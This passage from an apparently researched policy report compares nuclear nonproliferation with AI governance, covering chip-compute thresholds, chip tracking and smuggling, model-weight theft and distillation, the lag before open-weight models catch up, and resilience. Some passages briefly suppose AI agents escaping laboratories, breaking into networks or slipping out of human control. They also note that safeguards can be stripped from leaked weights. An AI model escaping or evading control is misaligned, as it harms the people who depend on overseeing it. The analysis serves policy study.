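North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It told the inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Their samples suggested that it had done so several times, so it was probably hiding some of its plutonium. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in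 2006.

Inspectors had caught North Korea's false declaration within about a year, but other governments had few good ways to enforce the rules, because China resisted sanctions and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. In Iraq, inspectors had missed the cheating, but in North Korea the failure was one of enforcement. An AI agency could fail in either way, and better inspection technology would help only with detection.

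Iran has never left the treaty. The IAEA's Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and in a 2015 deal with six powers Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the limit. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That uranium contains about 264 kg of the isotope used in bombs, and the IAEA counts 25 kg of the isotope as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran therefore had enough material for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further.

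Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed facilities since, though they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. On 13 November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

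Before the attacks, the IAEA could tell other governments roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had. It no longer knows what has become of the stockpile. The attacks may have set back Iran's programme, but they also left inspectors without most of their knowledge of it.

### The regime in 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, they failed to agree on a final document for the third review in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a main obstacle was the draft's statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the statement. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iran's inspected facilities.

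Negotiators had already cut a lot from the text to win agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they removed their concerns about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

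The conference's failure is weaker evidence that the treaty is collapsing than it may seem. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. No member's obligations changed, and the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage. Two nuclear-armed states bombed sites under international inspection, and other governments may decide that accepting inspectors offers little protection. They may also decide that it is dangerous to come as close to building a bomb as Iran did.

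The treaty's long-term record is good. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. Three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb after promising under the treaty not to.

### Why most countries have no bomb

The treaty has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country has less reason to build a bomb if it can trust that its neighbours aren't building one. But countries that had already decided against nuclear weapons found it easy to sign. Sweden, for example, had largely given up its own project by the time it joined. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb.

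Alliances also discouraged proliferation, through both reassurance and coercion. Japan and West Germany could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plutonium plant in the 1970s after the United States threatened their relationship, a threat that worked because South Korea depended on American troops. Military force has a more mixed record. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret nuclear programme.

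Only about 30 of nearly 200 countries ever seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, which are expensive, unpopular with many voters and useless for most of what governments do. Of the explanations for the limited spread of nuclear weapons, this lack of interest applies least to AI, because almost every government and large company wants more capable AI. If it was a major reason so few countries built the bomb, a treaty with the same rules would achieve much less for AI.

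### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June. An international authority would control uranium mining and run all dangerous nuclear plants, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would surrender its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

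The order mattered because, under the American version, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had a stockpile. If the system then broke down, the Americans would have kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make more. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan also faced other obstacles, and that Stalin may well have refused any plan that admitted inspectors. He already had scientists working on a bomb with the help of stolen American designs.

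The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 fixed the nuclear lead of five countries, and nearly every country joined it. Both superpowers kept their weapons, and the countries that renounced them were weaker and got something in return. The Baruch Plan of 1946, often cited as proof that rivals reject an agreement that fixes one side's lead, would have put the Soviet Union in second place, and it could not work without Soviet consent. An AI agreement that kept China permanently behind the United States would resemble the Baruch Plan. If the two countries together limited everyone else, the agreement would resemble the Nonproliferation Treaty, and it would be easier to negotiate but hardly fairer.

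### Proposals for AI

In 2023, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested an IAEA for AI, with authority over projects above some threshold of ability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. They said little about what a government would get in return for admitting inspectors.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, proposes an exchange. In Hatz's summary, members would commit to regulating their own advanced AI, sharing its benefits widely and jointly denying essential inputs to countries that stayed outside. Advanced chips would have the role that uranium has in the nuclear bargain.

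O'Keefe's plan could avoid one weakness of its namesake, Atoms for Peace. A country that received a research reactor under that program also gained equipment and training that it could use for weapons work. A country can use an AI model over the internet without holding the chips or the weights. That makes the benefits safer to share but also easier to take away. A supplier could cut off a government that ran its hospitals or tax office on a foreign model, so that government might reasonably ask for chips instead.

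Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager (2024) call another option "NPT+", which combines limits on the spread of a technology with norms on how the countries that have it may use it. This would fill a gap, because the Nonproliferation Treaty has no rules on when the five nuclear states may use their bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such an arrangement can divide the world into haves and have-nots, as critics of the nuclear regime have long complained. They also revive the idea behind the Baruch Plan, while conceding that it would require countries to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

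### The critics, and a reply

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, think the IAEA has been extraordinarily successful, but for reasons that do not apply to AI. Inspectors can find tiny traces of the materials a bomb requires, whereas AI is mostly software with countless uses. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides when a medicine can go on sale, and an international panel like the one that reviews climate science.

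Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology, so treating it like a weapon distracts from practical rules for particular uses, such as medicine or finance.

These are strong objections to an agency that tries to control AI in general, because no inspector could track every copy of a published model or every hospital that uses one. They are weaker against an agency that watches only the training of the most advanced models, which takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. The alternatives also have limits. An FDA for AI could stop a dangerous product from being sold in one country, but it couldn't reassure that country about a rival's laboratory. A scientific panel could tell governments what the risks are, but it couldn't find out whether anyone was breaking an agreement.

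In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argues for inspecting chips. He examined three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The most important preparations are to develop affordable ways to check what chips have been used for without exposing the owner's secrets, and to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with powers that governments can quickly extend when the political will appears. The IAEA developed in a similar way. It opened more than a decade before the Nonproliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its work, and gained its wider powers much later.

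Another difficulty with the name "IAEA for AI" is that the Nonproliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which would be the privileged members of any similar arrangement. A better precedent may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their medium-range missiles. American inspectors spent years stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could measure and X-ray containers as they left, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Both countries accepted intrusive checks because each could inspect the other on the same terms.

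### What an AI inspector would measure

Suppose a treaty limited the amount of computing that anyone could use to train a single model. An inspector would need to know how many chips a developer had and what they had been doing:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reports that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 operations as a threshold for closer scrutiny. A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, and 1,000 chips would reach it in nine and a half months. With cooling, 1,000 chips use roughly 1.4 megawatts, so a violator could house them in an ordinary industrial building.

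A limit of 10^27 operations would be far easier to enforce, because the same 1,000 chips would need almost 80 years to reach it. Reaching it within a year would take roughly 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or a power company. A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous models, but violations would be easier to hide.

Technical progress makes this worse. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a level of performance that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years, even if the chips themselves did not improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the limit by an amount based on tests of what models can do. Several of them work independently or for PauseAI, a campaign group.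 They want a global mechanism for pausing AI development but accept that some of the hardware controls they describe are not ready to use.

Yonadav Shavit described in 2023 how inspectors might check the chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce training records that accounted for their snapshots. If a share f of the declared chips have snapshots that would reveal work on a forbidden model, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of n chips is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance requires a sample of 44 chips if a tenth of the declared chips have such snapshots, and about 460 if one in a hundred do.

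But the calculation covers only declared chips. A developer with a secret data centre could pass every inspection of its official one, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose registering chips and tracking them from the factory to each owner, so that inspectors would know how many were missing.

| What the inspector checks | Possible method | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
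| How many chips there are, and where | Register of sales, visits, serial numbers | Smuggled or unregistered chips, small sites |
| How much training has taken place | Power use, logs, snapshots from sampled chips | Runs on undeclared chips, or just under the limit |
| What a model can do | Tests before release | Abilities that the tests miss |
| Who has the weights | Security audits | Copies on any private computer |

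The need for secrecy limits inspection even at declared sites. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build a bomb, but an AI inspector who could read a model's weights would have access to the product itself, so governments would fear spying and companies would fear theft. Coded snapshots might let inspectors check a developer's account without reading the model, but only if both sides trusted the chips' software, which would be hard for China if the chips were American.

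### Whether Washington and Beijing want the same thing

The Nonproliferation Treaty became possible when both superpowers wanted it. Moscow feared that West Germany would get access to nuclear weapons, and Washington worried about further spread, especially after China's first test in 1964. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, add that each superpower could by then destroy the other, so neither expected to win by refusing the treaty. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

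The two governments currently disagree about who should have the technology. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, the country whose cooperation a treaty would need. Xi Jinping has urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that Xi hosted in November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". A joint effort to keep advanced AI from other countries would contradict both positions.

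The United States and China have more in common on accidents and loss of control, because an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in either country could damage both. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange by November.

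On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A common way of testing would be useful if the two countries later agreed on a limit, though sharing methods would not let either check the other's models.

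Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's official news agency gave a less specific account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. Neither mentions inspectors, and it would be very hard for outsiders to verify whether a person had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

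The dialogue so far is more like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow than the Nonproliferation Treaty. A hotline requires no inspections and doesn't limit what either side builds, but it can prevent misunderstandings, such as Beijing mistaking an American AI agent's break-in to a Chinese network for a deliberate attack. Its value depends on how soon each government learns of incidents at its own companies, which may be slow to notice them, as OpenAI was with the attack on Hugging Face. The dispute over chips was still unresolved after Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

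## Controlling uranium, AI chips and model weights

The United States can decide who may buy American chips without China's agreement, and countries that sell nuclear equipment restrict their exports without every buyer's consent. In both cases, a government tries to stop people from making something dangerous by withholding an ingredient. This works best when the ingredient is scarce, inspectors can detect and measure it, and nothing can replace it. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet all three conditions. AI chips meet them for a while, and the weights of a finished model barely meet them.

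### Guarding an ingredient

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and weapons usually contain uranium enriched to around 90%. Plutonium is produced in reactors and has to be chemically separated from the spent fuel. Both processes need specialised plants, and even a terrorist group with a perfect bomb design cannot build a bomb without fissile material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling this material took enormous effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but accepts that the physical bottleneck made control at least somewhat enforceable.

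The IAEA bases its inspections on the "significant quantity", the amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20%). People often mistake these figures for the minimum that a bomb requires, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has argued that the IAEA's figures for both materials should be about one-eighth as large, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Money is one obstacle to lowering them. Halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, Moore notes, and the agency is already short of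 funds.

The IAEA also estimates how quickly a well-prepared country could turn stolen material into bomb parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form would take 7–10 days, material still in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors need to notice a theft before that time runs out.

How well inspectors can detect a theft from a plant's accounts depends on the form of the material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of uranium-235, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, and inspectors then measure 319 kg. The material unaccounted for is (300 + 120 − 100) − 319 = 1 kg. Measurement error may explain the difference if the plant handles uranium as powder or gas, but the difference should be zero if it handles sealed fuel assemblies that inspectors can count.

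Like the fuel assemblies, AI chips can be counted individually, so in this respect they are easier to audit than plutonium. A data centre that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 500 should have 11,500. If inspectors count 11,300, then 200 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

### The plan in Superintelligence Strategy

The best-known plan for controlling AI in this way is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that governments treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The plan relies on deterrence to manage rivalry between great powers. Any country that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The plan's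 nonproliferation measures are meant for terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not deter.

The measures start with "compute security". Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped any chips declared obsolete. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That is plausible for the biggest ones, but a thousand chips fit in an ordinary industrial building.

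Engineers can also build controls into chips, but not into uranium. For example, a chip could reveal its approximate location by answering coded messages from computers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a message reaches the chip and the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 km of the computer. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, so that smugglers couldn't combine thousands of them into a cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features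 to reduce the number of working chips in the wrong hands, but not to provide perfect security.

Information security is meant to protect model weights and research secrets. Companies would give staff access only to what they need, check new employees more thoroughly, and get warnings from intelligence agencies about hackers' methods. These measures would defend against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out the most capable states is implausible, because it would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

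If Chinese spies can steal a model, keeping it from terrorists depends partly on how well China guards its copy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and argue that Beijing shares Washington's interest in guarding the model, much as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its uranium. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Beijing would have to agree to the ban too, but Xi Jinping has been promoting open-source AI.

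The remaining measures are safeguards in the models and in the services that provide them. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter users' prompts and the model's answers, and interrupt the model's internal processing when it involves weapons. Scientists with a good reason could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm.

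Hendrycks and colleagues expect each safeguard to make up for weaknesses in the others. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. But anyone who has the weights on their own computer can switch off the filters and train the model not to refuse. That is why a version of Meta's open-weight model with its safeguards removed did so badly in Tech Against Terrorism's test.

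### How many chips a given ability takes

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train. A leading chip of 2023, such as Nvidia's H100, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so training the model in that time takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Because 29,000 chips cost around a billion dollars, few enough buyers can afford them that their purchases can be watched. But Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the number of chips needed for the same ability falls by nearly two-thirds each year.

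| Years after the first such model | Chips needed to train an equally capable one in 100 days | Uranium-235 in a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 25 kg |
| 1 | 9,600 | 25 kg |
| 2 | 3,200 | 25 kg |
| 3 | 1,100 | 25 kg |
| 5 | 120 | 25 kg |

After about seven and a half years, eight chips would be enough. The table leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, so the number needed would fall faster than it shows. But the threefold rate is an average across language models, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall more slowly. If it halved each year, the job would still take about 3,600 chips after three years.

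In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first governments would only have to guard large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more invasive and less effective every year.

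Nuclear technology has also advanced. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that older plants used, and they are easier to hide. But their operators still have to produce kilograms of material for each bomb.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that computing power is the best guide to what an AI can do, citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its score on standard tests. This correlation is a good reason to count chips to find out who can build the most capable models. But it doesn't show that a given score will always take the same amount of computing, which would have to be true for controlling chips to work like controlling uranium.

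In the third year, someone with 1,100 chips can match the best model of three years earlier, but by then companies with hundreds of thousands of chips have built much better ones. Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. Export controls can limit the number of organisations able to build the best models, but they can't permanently stop a particular ability, such as helping a beginner to make smallpox, from spreading.

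Which of these matters more depends on the danger. A hacker with a three-year-old model may look for flaws that defenders with newer models have already found and repaired. But a virus that could kill millions is just as deadly when better models exist. Although Toner grants that frontier models can help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine development, she doesn't think this is enough by itself.

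### Smuggled and rented chips

An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium at a power station knows something is wrong, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares chips with fissile material but points out that AI has no such clear line between civilian and military use. A company can train a weather model and a hacking model on the same chips. Chip controls therefore depend on who the buyer is, which smugglers can lie about.

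The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, which would be enough for almost five of the training runs in the calculation above. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. Grunewald and Fist also found that the American agency in charge had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

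The most detailed evidence from 2026 is a criminal case. In March, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of the scheme, and more than $500 million worth went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000–60,000, the servers sent in those weeks held roughly 8,000–12,500 chips. According to the calculation, that is about the number needed a year after the first model.

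Prosecutors also allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a theft of nuclear material includes dummy fuel assemblies, false records and material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Each of these tricks would work with chips. Counting chips is only reliable if inspectors also check that they are genuine, for instance by running a calculation on each one.

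Uranium has to be inside the bomb, but AI chips can be used remotely, so some people can rent them abroad instead of smuggling them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of data, which they used to train models on about 300 rented servers. Such rentals were generally legal. Tracking each chip's location would not have flagged this use, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

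The controls have still had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without the manufacturer's support.

American policy has meanwhile become less strict. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, which is at least as fast as the chip in the calculation, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The following month the Commerce Department began considering licences for it case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Toner told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there was "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what the controls were for. If they are meant to hold back China's best laboratories, selling those laboratories H200s defeats that purpose, but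 if the aim is to keep track of chips so that terrorists can't get them, as in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a licensed sale is better than smuggling because it leaves a record.

None of the evidence here involves terrorists buying thousands of chips. A terrorist group would be much more likely to use a model that someone else had trained.

### Copying a finished model

When Klaus Fuchs gave American bomb designs to Moscow, he saved Soviet scientists a lot of work, but they still had to produce the plutonium and didn't test a bomb until 1949. Model weights are more like a finished weapon than a design, since whoever has them can use the model without repeating the training. Unlike a working bomb, weights can also be put online for others to download, which Girish Sastry and colleagues saw as one limit of the comparison with uranium.

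A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes if each weight is stored in half a byte. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy the file in just over an hour. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has enough memory to run it, so a stolen model could be running the same day. The IAEA's shortest conversion time for nuclear material is about a week, and it assumes that a country has already built and tested everything else.

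Developers can at least slow the copying. If a data centre limited each outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, copying the file over one connection would take more than four and a half days, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They don't stop an employee who can change the settings, or someone who carries the file out on a drive.

It is hard to share model weights with only some people, as Meta learned in 2023. That February it offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove the weights, but it couldn't know how many copies existed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of spread irreversible.

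A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with those companies and favours strict chip controls, so it had reasons to publicise the case, but distillation is well known and it works. Securing weights and tracking chips would not prevent it, although checks on customers might.

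Developers publish capable models themselves, so most of the time nobody has to steal them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient, now that people can run models like DeepSeek's on their own hardware. This is right about models already in circulation, but controls may still be useful for models that no one has yet published.

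| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for a given ability | Roughly constant | Falls every year | One copy |
| What an owner notices after a theft | A measurable shortage | Missing serial numbers | Perhaps nothing, since the original remains |
| Time from theft to use | Days to weeks for a prepared country | Months to train a model, days to run an existing one | Hours to days |
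| Use from a distance | Impossible | Possible by renting | Possible through the developer's service |
| Chance of getting it back | Good if police find it | Good if police find it | None once the weights are public |

Chip controls still have some value after a model's weights become public. One server may be enough to run a single copy, but thousands of agents searching for software flaws at once need many more chips. A small group could get advice from a published model much more easily than it could run an operation on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

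### What the delay is worth

In practice, terrorists and most other people get access to a new ability when an open-weight model catches up with the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the lag was four to seven months on cyber tasks. Stephen Casper's forecast that open-weight models will match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 by about Christmas implies a lag of about six months.

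These estimates come from tests, and a developer can prepare a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work, so the true lag may be longer. The lag also depends on a few companies, and would grow if they stopped publishing their best weights, even if their research continued at the same speed.

Toner calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, and she thinks governments should use it to build defences. She suggests helping power and water companies improve their computer security, and adding new AI tools to defensive software before attackers have equivalents. Her suggestions for biological attacks are stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, better disease monitoring and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. She describes these ideas as sketches because she is not an expert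 in either field.

Four to seven months is enough to repair many software flaws, though some hospitals and factories use equipment that is hard to update. Even the exceptionally fast development of a Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months from the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. But Toner's buffer can start before any model has the ability, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. In 2025 she thought it had already started for models that could help beginners make known pathogens. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to beginners from the models of mid-2025, which suggests there was more time than she feared.

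Those who want stricter controls can reply that even a few extra months are valuable. Suppose a defence will be ready in twelve months and attackers will be able to strike in four, leaving people exposed for eight months. Delaying the release of open-weight models by three months would cut the exposure to five. If an attack is equally likely in each of those months, the delay removes more than a third of the risk. If no one were building the defence, the same delay would mostly just postpone the danger.

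However, delay might prevent some attacks entirely, because dangerous groups don't last forever. Japanese police arrested Aum Shinrikyo's leader within two months of the subway attack. If he had been waiting for a model that could teach his biologists, even a short delay would have kept him from using it.

Toner agrees with part of this reply. She supports "limited, targeted" efforts to postpone the spread of a dangerous ability, and she values the existing practice of keeping frontier models private at first. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. A government can enforce a rule by watching a few large companies when an ability takes 29,000 chips, but it would have to watch universities, small businesses and people's homes when the ability takes only eight.

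She acknowledges that her own proposal could fail if AI advances very quickly or if several new dangers arrive at once. It also addresses only misuse. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to systems that escape human control, because people have experience with dangerous tools but not with machines more capable than themselves.

Delaying the release of model weights can also hurt defenders. A small hospital's security team may rely on an open-weight model because it can't afford a closed one or can't send patients' data to another company. The case for delay is therefore strongest when a model has abilities that help attackers much more than defenders. The ability to give detailed help with making a pathogen is a better reason to delay release than the ability to find software flaws, which both sides need.

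### Resilience as an alternative to denial

If denial only works for a limited time, people also need to be able to withstand the harm it fails to prevent. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a 2026 RAND paper by Brian Jackson, begins its case for resilience with accidents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every way small failures will combine. Adding AI agents to power grids and supply chains would make these systems more complicated and faster.

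Jackson argues that countries that cope better with these accidents will gain an economic advantage. In one of his hypothetical cases, AI brings slightly more benefit than harm, and a country that adopts it late but suffers 5% less harm eventually overtakes the leader. Suppose each country gains $100 billion a year from AI and the leader loses $95 billion to accidents and misuse, for a net gain of $5 billion. The latecomer would lose about $90 billion, making its net gain almost twice as large. The advantage is smaller if resilience is expensive, and it largely disappears if accidents are rare.

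Many of Jackson's measures have precedents in Cold War civil defence and in preparations for terrorism after 9/11, when the American government encouraged people to be ready to look after themselves for a few days. He suggests that someone who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a separate account that it can't reach. He also suggests that companies limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and plan how they would operate if their AI failed. Power and telephone companies should, in his view, keep manual controls even if these are less efficient, and data centres should be able to shut down one misbehaving system without cutting off other customers.

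He also proposes a version of "See Something, Say Something", the campaign that asked Americans to report suspicious behaviour, for people who notice an AI system misbehaving. He admits that the public's reports about terrorism had limited accuracy and value. The other historical evidence is not much stronger. The fallout shelters of the 1950s and 1960s were never tested in a nuclear war, and many experts doubted that they would have saved people near a hydrogen bomb.

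Ordinary failures provide better evidence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals that could switch to paper records kept treating many of their patients. Those records would also have helped if a terrorist or an AI agent had caused the failure. Denial requires anticipating who might attack and what they would need, whereas a backup is useful whatever went wrong. Stockpiled masks and disease monitoring would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money is not wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

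Resilience can't replace denial for the worst dangers, because an engineered pandemic might kill millions even with a good response. Jackson focuses on damage below that level, where countries have time to recover and learn.

Companies also tend to spend too little on protection. A firm that pays for more of it can still suffer when a supplier or a neighbour on the same network fails, which makes the investment less attractive. After 9/11, researchers noticed this problem in critical infrastructure and recommended that businesses work together. Jackson adds that regional or national governments could take the lead. An electricity company can pay for its own manual controls, but it can't require the telephone company whose lines it depends on to do the same.

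## Keeping dangerous means from non-state groups

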